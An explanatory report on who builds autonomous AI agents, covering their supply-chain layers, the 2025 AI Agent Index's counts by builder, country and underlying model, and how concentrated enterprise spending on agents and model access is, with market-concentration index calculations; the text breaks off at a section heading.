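# Who builds autonomous AI agents, and what the concentration of their development means for governance

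## What an AI agent is made of and who supplies each part

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of steps through other software, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent asked to book a week in Naples can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger details and pay. Most agents are built around a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. More ordinary software, called scaffolding, connects the model to tools, stores a memory of the work so far and limits what the system may do. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes current agents as foundation models with scaffolding for planning, memory and tool use.

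One company seldom supplies all the parts of an agent. A young firm may write the scaffolding and rent the model, while a payment network processes payments and an airline decides whether to give the agent access. Whether a few companies dominate agent development therefore depends on which part one counts.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Unlike a chatbot that answers a message and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent reads a photo of each receipt, extracts the amount and submits the claim. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent asks whether it may look up the company's policy, then uses what it has learned to continue.

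Researchers have never agreed on a definition of an AI agent. People in cybernetics, economics and philosophy were arguing about artificial agency long before language models existed. To sort products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of thirty leading agents, required four properties and used a practical test for most of them.

- Autonomy: the system does most of the work itself, though it may come back to a person for critical decisions.
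- Goal complexity: given only a high-level instruction, it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. A tool call is a request to other software, such as a search for fares.
- Interaction with an environment: it has write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them, and it chooses which tools to use.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new, related tasks.

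A chatbot that recommends three hotels does not meet the criteria because, however general it may be, it changes nothing. A script that rebooks cancelled flights by a fixed rule changes a good deal, but it also fails because it cannot handle an unusual request. The thresholds are low, since booking a trip takes far more than three tool calls, and Staufer and colleagues use them to decide what to include in a list, not as a theory of agency. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), one source of the four properties, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat goal complexity and generality as matters of degree, which seems more accurate.

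### One booking, layer by layer

In November 2026, an AI travel agent made by the startup Booked AI found, paid for and ticketed a real flight in a single conversation with a customer. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes the other companies involved in the transaction.

The foundation model does the reasoning in such an agent, turning the request into steps and picking a fare that fits. The model provider decides how to train the model, what it should refuse, what to charge and whether to keep offering it. When the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider receives the text of each call, including the traveller's request and any search results the scaffolding sends. It may know little about the rest of the arrangement, such as what the customer's contract says or which actions need approval. With an open-weight model, whose parameters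 anyone can download, the builder can run everything on its own machines without the provider seeing any of it.

The agent builder, here Booked AI, controls the scaffolding, which is where a rule such as "never pay before the customer confirms" would normally go. The builder can log the whole session but cannot look inside a model it rents. Engineers also call the scaffolding the harness, and Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, argues that it accounts for much of what an agent can do. Liu cites an experiment in which developers put GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, into a loop that let it revise its work. Its accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored in a single pass. Booking travel is a very different task, so the size of the gain may differ there. But scaffolding also affects results on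 WildClawBench, a more recent benchmark that runs the same tasks with different scaffolding.

Tools and connectors come from yet more companies. Travelport, which links travel sellers to airlines, fetched the live offer. Basis Theory held the card number in a vault, and Mastercard supplied a token to pay with, so the agent never had the number. Mastercard's system also tied the payment to the flight and amount the customer had approved, and would have stopped it if the details had not matched. That safeguard is outside the model and the scaffolding, so it would work even if both failed. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation.

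The deployer is the business or person that configures an agent and puts it to work. Booked AI appears to fill this role itself. A corporate travel office might instead build its own agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, choosing which systems the agent can reach and when it must ask a manager. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product because the platform company cannot foresee every use and the deployer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

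Users set the goal, supply missing details and approve purchases. They see only what the builder shows them, and even seeing a lot may not help them judge the result. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reporter watched Google's Gemini agent click through dozens of flight-search screens for 21 minutes before it produced a $767 fare to Cancún. It stopped for passenger details and again for permission to buy. Google's ordinary AI search then found a fare $138 lower in under ten seconds, which the reporter would not have known about from watching the agent's every click.

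The last part is the websites and services on which the agent acts. In the Booked AI transaction, the airline remained the merchant and processed the payment. A website's owner can see and refuse incoming requests, but can't always tell whether a person or an agent sent them. In November, United Airlines blocked unauthorised outside agents from booking its flights, a month after JPMorgan Chase barred them from customer accounts, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. Travel companies also supply things that no model can, including the guaranteed inventory, cancellation terms and settlement with suppliers mentioned in PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction*.

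Some companies supply several of these layers. In the Cancún test, Google supplied the model, the agent and the flight-search site. PhocusWire reported in August 2026 that Google was also adding direct hotel booking to its AI search, with partners including Marriott and Booking.com. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent. But Staufer and colleagues found that every company they studied had limited control over how its agent interacts with outside tools.

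### Four kinds of builder

Frontier labs, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable foundation models and sell agents that run on them. Established software firms, such as Salesforce, ServiceNow and HubSpot, sold business software before agents existed and now add agents to it. Startups are young companies whose main product is an agent or another AI application, usually built on someone else's model. Examples include Booked AI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser. Open-source projects publish their agents' code for anyone to run or change. These projects often start in universities. Academic groups made 18 of the 67 agents that Casper and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2024, and 16 of those 18 had public code.

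Some builders fit more than one category. Google is a frontier lab that also sells workplace software to businesses. Microsoft has sold such software for decades, trains some models of its own and offers customers a platform for building agents. Staufer and colleagues list its Copilot Studio with the enterprise products but group Microsoft with the large AI companies when they discuss safety reporting. Anyone counting agents by type of builder therefore has to specify where these two companies belong. Some young companies, such as China's Moonshot AI, also train their own models. The "open source" label overlaps with the other three because it describes a licence rather than a type of business. For example, OpenAI publishes the scaffolding of Codex, its coding agent, but keeps its leading models closed, so Codex can be counted as both an open-source agent and a frontier lab's product.

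### Levels of autonomy

Builders also decide how much an agent does before it consults anyone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. For a trip they would look roughly like this, with an example that Feng and colleagues gave for each level in June 2025:

| Level | User's role | How the booking would run | Example |
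|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The traveller plans the trip; the agent suggests or summarises on request | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Traveller and agent divide the work, and the traveller can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks about preferences, such as layovers | Google's Gemini Deep Research, which compiles research reports |
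| L4 | Approver | The agent returns only for a password, a failure or sign-off on the payment | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent books everything; the traveller can read a log or press an off switch | The AI Scientist, which automates research |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They keep the model, tools and computer the same across all five levels and change only when the agent turns to the user. One product can also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, anywhere from L1 to L4 depending on its settings. Their minimum level for inclusion was L2.

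The scale measures independence, which is a poor proxy for danger. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator is highly autonomous and nearly harmless, while one that asks before each step but holds a company's payment credentials can do real damage if the person approving its requests stops reading them. Differences between scales also explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, yet Staufer and colleagues assign L5 to some business agents already on sale. One of the scales in the compendium ties autonomy to progress towards human-level general intelligence. Feng's scale depends only on whether a user can step in, so a modest agent that updates customer records whenever a new email arrives, without anyone's approval, can qualify as L5.

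### Many products, few models

A market can offer many agents and still depend on only a few models. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all sellers, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. If twenty booking agents each hold 5% of the market, the HHI for products is 20 × 5² = 500, which is very low. If all twenty rent one of three models, and these models serve 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, the HHI for models is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. These shares are invented, but the real pattern is similar, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

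The two kinds of concentration have different effects. If one company sold most agents, most users would get its approval screens and default permissions, whichever model the agents used. If many companies share one model, a price rise, an outage or a faulty update can affect all their products at once. But dependence on a few models also helps evaluators, who can focus on those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, argues that some protections, such as stopping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data, are more reliable when built into the model than when every builder must add overlapping safeguards.

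### Who answers, and who tests

Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. The model may have misread the request, the scaffolding may not have checked that the hotel and flight were for the same city, or the traveller may have approved the booking without looking. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difficulty of telling which to the supply chain, because no single party has full knowledge or control of it.

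Governments have started to define the parties involved in supplying and using agents. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, holds deploying organisations accountable for what their agents do and tells them to agree by contract how to divide duties with suppliers. A later revision, summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes the duties of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers. The EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. Neither scheme has an obvious place for an airline whose public web pages an agent clicks through.

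Naming a responsible party does not give that party control. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) describes a hypothetical specialist audit firm whose AI supplies a conclusion to another company's agent. The other company's system gathers the documents, selects the relevant evidence and records the approval. The audit firm may still have to answer for a conclusion that it can no longer fully justify. The first questions about any agent are therefore who can be held to account when it does harm and whether they could have prevented it.

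The other question is who follows which safety practices, including who tests their agents and how much of that testing they disclose. Liu recommends testing the model and scaffolding together, and Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model can falsely reassure buyers and regulators. A frontier lab can run the combined test on its own product. A startup can run it too, but without access to the internals of a model it rents. A deployer may assume that someone further up the supply chain has already run it.

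## Thirty leading agents counted by builder, country and underlying model

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026 and revised in May, is the closest thing to a census of AI agents. It describes thirty products as they stood on 31 December 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built ten of them. American companies built 21, and nearly all the agents from outside China run on models from those three labs. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the thirty, and their method favoured large companies.

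### Choosing and describing the thirty

The researchers began by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for the most significant agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They compared these with the 2024 edition of the Index, a Princeton leaderboard and AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products. They also consulted two experts on Chinese AI in case they had missed any Chinese agents.

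A candidate then had to have the four properties of agency described earlier and meet at least one test of impact:

- Public interest: at least 10,000 Google searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for an open-source project.
- Market significance: a developer worth at least $1 billion.
- Developer significance: a developer that belongs to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, has signed one of two sets of AI safety commitments, or appears in an earlier index of model transparency.

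The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), the press release for the Index, mentions only the valuation criterion, which makes it sound like a requirement. A small company could also qualify with 10,000 searches, which is few compared with the almost 350,000 that Claude Code had in its peak month.

Finally, the product had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and able to handle general tasks. These requirements ruled out agents that only write code or only analyse legal documents, and those that a company keeps for its own staff.

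Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields of information for each product, 1,350 in total. Each author handled certain fields for all thirty products, to keep the entries consistent, and a second author reviewed every entry. They used only public information, such as documentation, websites and demos, and ran no tests. In December 2025 they sent the companies the draft entries and gave them about four weeks to reply. Developers of only four of the thirty products sent substantive comments, so some mistakes that a company would have noticed may remain.

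In the current version, Staufer and colleagues count 227 fields with no public information found, compared with 198 in the press release. Most of these fields concern safety or how agents behave on other companies' websites. A company's name and place of incorporation are much easier to look up, so the counts of builders and countries are among the more dependable numbers in the Index.

### Who built them

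Staufer and colleagues group the products by how people use them. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five operate a browser, phone or desktop, and thirteen are enterprise platforms for automating business tasks. They do not group the products by kind of builder, so the table below uses this report's own assignments to sort their published list into the four kinds introduced earlier.

| Kind of builder | Number | Products |
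|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 10 | OpenAI's ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, ChatGPT Atlas, Codex and AgentKit; Google's Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise; Anthropic's Claude and Claude Code |
| Established software firms | 11 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, IBM watsonx Orchestrate, SAP Joule Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, ServiceNow AI Agents, HubSpot Breeze Agents, Zapier Agents, n8n Agents, Opera Neon, Alibaba MobileAgent, ByteDance Agent TARS |
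| Startups | 9 | Perplexity and its Comet browser, Manus, Glean Agents, Writer Action Agent, Browser Use, Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer, MiniMax Agent, Z.ai's AutoGLM |
| Open-source projects | 0 | |

The five Chinese builders are the hardest to classify. Alibaba and ByteDance are large internet companies that train their own models. ByteDance, best known for TikTok, is with the established software firms only because the other categories fit it even less well. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai also train models but are with the startups because they are young companies. If every company that runs its agent on its own model counted as a frontier lab, all five would move and the labs would have 15 products. Adding Microsoft, which also trains some models, would bring the total to 16, more than half the sample.

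A few other assignments are debatable. Opera made consumer web browsers, which are not quite business software, long before agents existed. n8n is young enough to count as a startup, but like Zapier it sold tools for automating office work before it offered agents. Browser Use publishes its agent's code, so it could go in the empty row for open-source projects. Staufer and colleagues list it as an enterprise product but discuss it with the browser agents.

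The number of products per company also depends on how each company packages its agents. The researchers combined a company's ready-made agents with its tools for building agents if they served similar purposes, and listed them separately if they were for different audiences. OpenAI has five entries and Microsoft has one, but these counts are a poor measure of how many agents people build or run with either company's software. The thirty products come from 22 companies, and only three of them are frontier labs.

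### Countries and open code

Five of the nine products from outside the United States are Chinese. SAP and n8n are German, Opera is Norwegian, and the company behind Manus is registered in the Cayman Islands. These are places of legal incorporation, which may differ from where people do the work. For example, *Butterfly Effect*, the World Economic Forum's profile of the company that makes Manus, lists the company's headquarters as Singapore.

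American companies account for 70% of the products but only 13 of the 22 builders, or 59%, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all appear more than once. Three of the twelve chat applications and two of the five browser agents are Chinese, but none of the thirteen enterprise platforms are. That absence may be due as much to the search method as to the state of Chinese business software, since the researchers read documentation only in English and Mandarin and started from American chatbots' suggestions.

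The country figures matter for governance because a government can most easily regulate companies in its own jurisdiction. Casper and colleagues, who found a similar American majority in the 2024 edition, suggested that policy work on the United States could have more leverage than work elsewhere. That seems reasonable for rules about how companies build agents, but it is less obvious for rules about how people use them, since a bank in Frankfurt can deploy an agent from San Francisco.

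Twenty-three of the thirty products are fully closed. The other seven, according to Staufer and colleagues, have open-source scaffolding: MobileAgent, Agent TARS, Browser Use, Gemini CLI, Codex, n8n and Writer's Action Agent. Every kind of builder in the sample has at least two of these, so open code is not limited to small or idealistic developers. Claude Code had 50,700 stars on GitHub in 2025 even though its code is closed, so popularity there is a poor guide to openness.

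### The models underneath

According to Staufer and colleagues, only the frontier labs and the Chinese developers run their agents on their own proprietary models. Most other builders rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The often-quoted finding that nearly all agents depend on these three families includes ten agents from the labs themselves, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own GPT models. Without those ten and the five Chinese products, fifteen agents remain, from Salesforce's Agentforce to Perplexity's Comet. Dependence on an outside supplier is an issue mainly for this half of the sample.

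Nine products, all of them enterprise platforms, let customers choose among models from different providers. If one provider raises its prices or has an outage, a customer can switch to another, though it would be wise to retest the agent. HubSpot's Breeze, by contrast, selects a model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. Staufer and colleagues think a choice of models may reduce the risk of lock-in. It does less for the market as a whole if the models on offer come mostly from the same three families, since customers who leave one large provider will usually end up with another.

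In the press release, Staufer warned that trouble with one model "could cascade across hundreds of AI agents". A sample of thirty can't establish that number, and the Index does not measure how quickly builders could switch to another model. But the basic worry is sound for any product tied to one supplier.

The way agents connect to their tools is also becoming standardised. Twenty of the thirty products, including twelve of the thirteen enterprise platforms, support the Model Context Protocol. Only six, all enterprise platforms, support Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Wide use of a shared protocol is a much milder form of concentration than wide use of a few models. Anyone can implement an open standard without paying its inventors or sending them data, whereas the provider of a closed model can change its price or withdraw it.

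### Whether the count shows that large firms dominate

The impact test favors large companies. A developer worth $1 billion passes it even if hardly anyone uses its agent, while a small company must attract searches or GitHub stars, or belong to one of the listed groups. Counting searches only partly offsets this because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, enterprise agents attract fewer searches than consumer products do. A small company that sells a useful agent to a few hundred accounting firms could easily miss the list. If big companies make up much of the sample, that is partly a result of these rules, so it isn't evidence that they dominate.

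The selection was biased toward well-known agents even before the test, because one of the researchers' prompts asked Claude to focus on agents "used by many people or from notable companies". An excellent but obscure agent could therefore be left off the list of 95.

The requirement that agents be general-purpose kept some coding tools in the count and others out. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all from frontier labs, are mainly coding tools, but the researchers accept such tools if they can do other work by writing code. Cursor, Devin and Replit Agent, coding agents made by startups, were among the 95 candidates but are not in the final thirty. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot is also missing, so the rule did not exclude only small companies. Without their three coding tools, the labs' share would fall from ten products in thirty (33%) to seven in 27 (26%).

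Excluding internal agents probably has the opposite effect. Frontier labs use agents in their own research and engineering, and Staufer and colleagues note that outsiders know much less about these internal systems than about public products. The ten products in the table may therefore understate how much agent development the labs do.

The count also gives every product equal weight, so Opera Neon counts as much as ChatGPT. If the thirty products had equal market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for their 22 builders would be 667, not far above the 500 in the earlier example of twenty equal booking agents, and by that measure the market would look very competitive. Finding out whether large firms dominate would require figures for use or spending that also covered small sellers and specialised agents.

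The sample is better evidence about models than about firm size, because the researchers did not select products by underlying model. But it contains few open-source builders, who can more easily use open-weight models, and the labs' own products raise the share of GPT, Claude and Gemini. It also predates early 2026, when interest surged in OpenClaw, an agent that began outside the large companies. The safest conclusion is that, at the end of 2025, well-known general-purpose agents from outside China usually ran on one of three model families. The Index doesn't show whether the same was true of the hundreds of smaller agents.

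### Why the two editions do not form a trend

Casper and colleagues traced 45 of the 67 systems in the 2024 edition to developers in the United States. Companies made 49 of the 67, and academic groups made the other 18. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the academic share fell from 27% to zero, and the share with public code fell from 49% to 23%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together made five of the 67 systems in the 2024 edition and eight of the thirty in the 2025 edition, if all of Google's agents are counted as DeepMind's. These differences alone do not show that the big labs pushed the universities out within a year.

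However, the researchers changed almost every rule that could affect these numbers.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Where candidates came from | Web searches, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists | Searches by AI models, checked against existing lists |
| Specialised agents | Included, with coding, research and robotics among them | Excluded |
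| Size or popularity | Not required | At least one test of impact |
| Unreleased systems | A few from leading companies, such as OpenAI's o3 | Excluded |
| Country | Where the developer was, or the first author's institution for academic work | Where the company was incorporated |
| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |

Academic papers and benchmark leaderboards are good places to find university projects. In the 2024 edition, about three quarters of the systems specialised in software engineering or computer use. A university coding agent that qualified then would probably fail several of the 2025 rules, since it may write only code, need some programming to set up and attract few searches. We therefore cannot infer from the count of zero in the 2025 edition whether universities stopped building agents.

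The decline in public code partly has the same cause. Nearly all the academic systems in the 2024 edition had public code, compared with 17 of the 49 company systems (35%). Removing the academic systems lowers the overall share from 49% to 35%, which is more than half of the apparent fall to 23%. Other rule changes may explain the rest, or companies may have become more secretive. The two editions don't contain enough information to tell which.

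Even the response rate has this problem. The share of developers who replied to the researchers fell from 36% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of academic groups, which had been quick to answer. The questions also changed. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only nine fields stayed the same, 16 were adapted from earlier ones and 16 were new.

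The American majority is the one result that held across both editions, at 67% in the first and 70% in the second. Because the two editions selected agents by such different rules, their agreement is some evidence that the majority was not an accident of one method. But the first edition covered only systems described in English, and the second added only Mandarin, so both could have missed agents from the same countries. Measuring a trend would require applying one set of rules to both dates, for instance by screening the agents of 2024 with the 2025 criteria. The 2025 edition is still the latest on the AI Agent Index website, so there is no third set of figures to compare.

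## Where the money goes in enterprise spending on agents

Spending data give more weight to agents that earn more, whereas the AI Agent Index counts products. The most detailed recent figures are in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's annual report on what businesses spend on AI. Menlo estimates that enterprise spending on AI deployment reached $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier, and that frontier labs receive 69% of it, up from 50%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which does best in its figures. Company accounts, payment data and a survey by one of OpenAI's investors also point to a market dominated by a few labs, but they differ on which lab is ahead.

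### What the $177 billion covers

Deployment spending is what businesses pay to use AI, excluding the cost of training models. Menlo's previous report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put the market at $37 billion, including $4 billion for training infrastructure. Menlo now uses $33 billion for comparison, which leaves out that infrastructure.

Agents account for much of this money but not all of it. Menlo credits them with the acceleration in spending and points to OpenRouter, another of its investments, which gives developers access to hundreds of models. Agents now generate 80% of its tokens, the small chunks of text that providers count to measure and bill for use. But large companies often buy their models elsewhere. In late 2025, Tully and colleagues found that only 16% of the AI systems enterprises had deployed were true agents, able to plan, act and adapt to feedback.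 Agent platforms such as Salesforce's Agentforce earned about $750 million that year, or 2% of the $37 billion. Agents' share has probably grown a lot since, but the $177 billion still includes chatbots and simpler tools.

The labs' own accounts suggest that the total is also a run rate, meaning the recent pace of spending extrapolated to a full year, although a Russian news report on the findings, *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026), calls it annual spending. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) gives Menlo's dollar figure for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together as $122.7 billion. Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026), which summarises the company's filing for its stock market listing. It earned less than $4.6 billion in all of 2025,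 so its revenue for the twelve months to September was below $38 billion. OpenAI's was below $40 billion, since its quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). If the total covered those twelve months, Google would have had to earn the remaining $45 billion or more, which is hard to believe of a company with 9% of enterprise spending on model access. Multiplying Anthropic's and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four gives about $108 billion, which leaves a more plausible $15 billion for Google.

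This is only a rough check because the accounts cover worldwide revenue, while Menlo surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers in the United States. OpenAI's revenue also includes consumer subscriptions, although its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now bring in most of it, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

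The research group Epoch AI, which doesn't rely on Menlo's survey, offers a better check on the labs' share. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August. It cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry, including consumer products, was earning $175 billion a year in June and approaching $200 billion by August. The two companies were therefore receiving between half and three fifths of the industry's revenue. This supports the claim that a few labs receive most of the revenue, though it can't confirm a figure as exact as 69%.

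Any such share depends on what the total includes. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares 2025 estimates of "the AI market" that range from Menlo's $37 billion to $1.478 trillion from the research firm Gartner, which defines the market far more broadly. The labs' half of Menlo's $33 billion would be about 1% of Gartner's total.

### Who earns it, task by task

Applications, the finished products that employees use, account for $77.3 billion of Menlo's total. Of that, $34 billion goes to coding tools, $25 billion to chatbots and about $18 billion to everything else. AI-native companies, meaning those founded to sell AI, hold 96% of the coding market, while established software firms hold 91% of the market in IT, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources.

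Most of the 96% belongs to the frontier labs, which Menlo evidently counts as AI-native, rather than to startups. According to Rojas, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together earn $24 billion, or 70% of the coding market, up from about $1 billion the year before. Revenue for the other sellers, led by startups such as Cursor, Cognition and Factory, grew 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion, which implies that they earned about $3.5 billion in 2025. Despite that growth, their share of the market fell from almost 80% to 30%.

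Some of the independents' revenue also ends up with the labs. Suppose a customer pays a coding startup $100 and the startup spends $60 of it on access to Anthropic's Claude. The startup would have $100 in a ranking by sales, but only $40 left for staff and other costs. A coding startup's supplier is often also its largest competitor. Anthropic increasingly sells both models and finished products to the same businesses. Among customers that had spent at least $100,000 with it over the previous year, more than half used both its developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, compared with around 30% at the end of 2025.

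The established firms have large shares of much smaller markets. Even if they held the entire $18 billion outside coding and chatbots, they would earn less than the labs earn from coding agents alone. But there is good evidence that they are keeping their customers. Of the year's increase in AI spending, 13% came from software budgets and stayed with existing suppliers that had added AI to their products, while 9% moved from those budgets to new AI suppliers. Menlo also found that companies rarely replace core systems such as Salesforce or Workday with AI products. Tully and colleagues suggested in 2025 that established firms do best where reliability and connections to existing systems matter more than rapid improvement.

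Menlo may underestimate established software firms, because its 2025 figures left out AI features built into existing software, such as the assistant in Intuit's accounting products. If the 2026 figures follow the same rule, they would leave out the added revenue when a software firm adds an agent to a product and raises the subscription price. Okta, which manages employees' logins for businesses, looked instead at which applications people at more than 20,000 organisations opened. It found that established firms still hold most of the enterprise market, although AI-native startups are growing fast. Usage and spending can easily differ like this, because thousands of office workers may open an assistant that came with their email while a few dozen engineers run up a far larger bill with a coding agent.

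### How concentrated the sale of model access is

Most of the labs' money comes from outside coding. They receive $122.7 billion in total, but the whole application market is worth only $77.3 billion. At least $45 billion of their revenue must therefore come from elsewhere, presumably in large part from selling access to their models. Businesses buy this access through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a model, and they pay for each request. Menlo estimates that Anthropic now receives 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. In 2025 the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%.

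Because the Herfindahl-Hirschman index squares each share, it gives large sellers extra weight. A company with 50% of a market contributes 2,500 points and one with 5% only 25. For model access, the sums are:

- 2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770
- 2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

Small sellers hardly change these results. Together they had 12% of the market in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Even if one company had held that entire share, it would have added only 144 points to the index in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score. That number fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in a year.

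In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. Enterprise model access was above both thresholds in 2025 and is now far above them. The agencies use these thresholds to decide which mergers to scrutinize, particularly those that would raise the index by more than 100 points. A company breaks no rule by attracting enough customers to reach a large share, and the index rose almost 1,300 points between 2025 and 2026 mainly because Anthropic grew. Anthropic's growth added 1,425 points and OpenAI's added 232, while Google's decline subtracted 360.

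These calculations depend on shares that Menlo estimated. For the 2025 report, Tully and colleagues asked companies how they divided their AI work among models, weighted the answers by company size and compared the results with published accounts. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies. Its January 2026 report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%, roughly twice Menlo's figure from the month before. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that respondents expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Each investor's survey thus ranked a company in its own portfolio first. The samples also differ, because a16z surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but that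 may not explain so large a gap.

Model access is highly concentrated by either investor's figures. The shares that a16z's respondents expected give an index of 53² + 18² + 18² = 3,457, which is also well above both thresholds.

The companies' revenue fits Menlo's order better. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, so Anthropic had 63% of their combined revenue, close to the 64% calculated from Menlo's API shares. The match is partly luck, because the revenue figures are biased in both directions. OpenAI's total includes consumer subscriptions, which make it look larger as a supplier to businesses. You and Bye point out that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only the part it receives, which makes Anthropic look larger.

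### Leaders change and customers buy from several labs

High concentration has not protected the leading company so far. Tully and colleagues put OpenAI's share of enterprise model spending at 50% in 2023, with 12% for Anthropic and 7% for Google. Those three shares alone give a concentration index of 2,693, close to the figure for 2025, when a different company led. Google tripled its share to 21% by 2025 and then lost more than half of it in a year.

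Payment records suggest that the race is still close. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks which AI suppliers its business customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which gained 2.2 percentage points in a month. Because one business can pay several suppliers, these figures are not market shares and should not be put into the index. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or about half of those buying AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

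Among Ramp's customers, the top 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports, based on Anthropic's filing, that five unnamed customers made up roughly a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

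Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, which fits Menlo's finding that coding is the largest category of AI applications. But growth had slowed. Overall AI spending on Ramp rose 1.65% that month, or about 22% at an annual rate, far below the 5.4-fold increase that Menlo measured. The average price per token fell 21% in the same month. Sellers in a concentrated market would normally keep prices up, so the fall suggests that the labs still compete hard.

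Ramp's sample omits large companies that pay through other providers, many of which buy models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Official statistics can't fill this gap, because the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, which measures adoption but not how revenue is divided among the labs. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with surveys by the Census Bureau and the consultancy McKinsey, and concludes that there is no single rate of AI adoption.

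### The cloud companies' share

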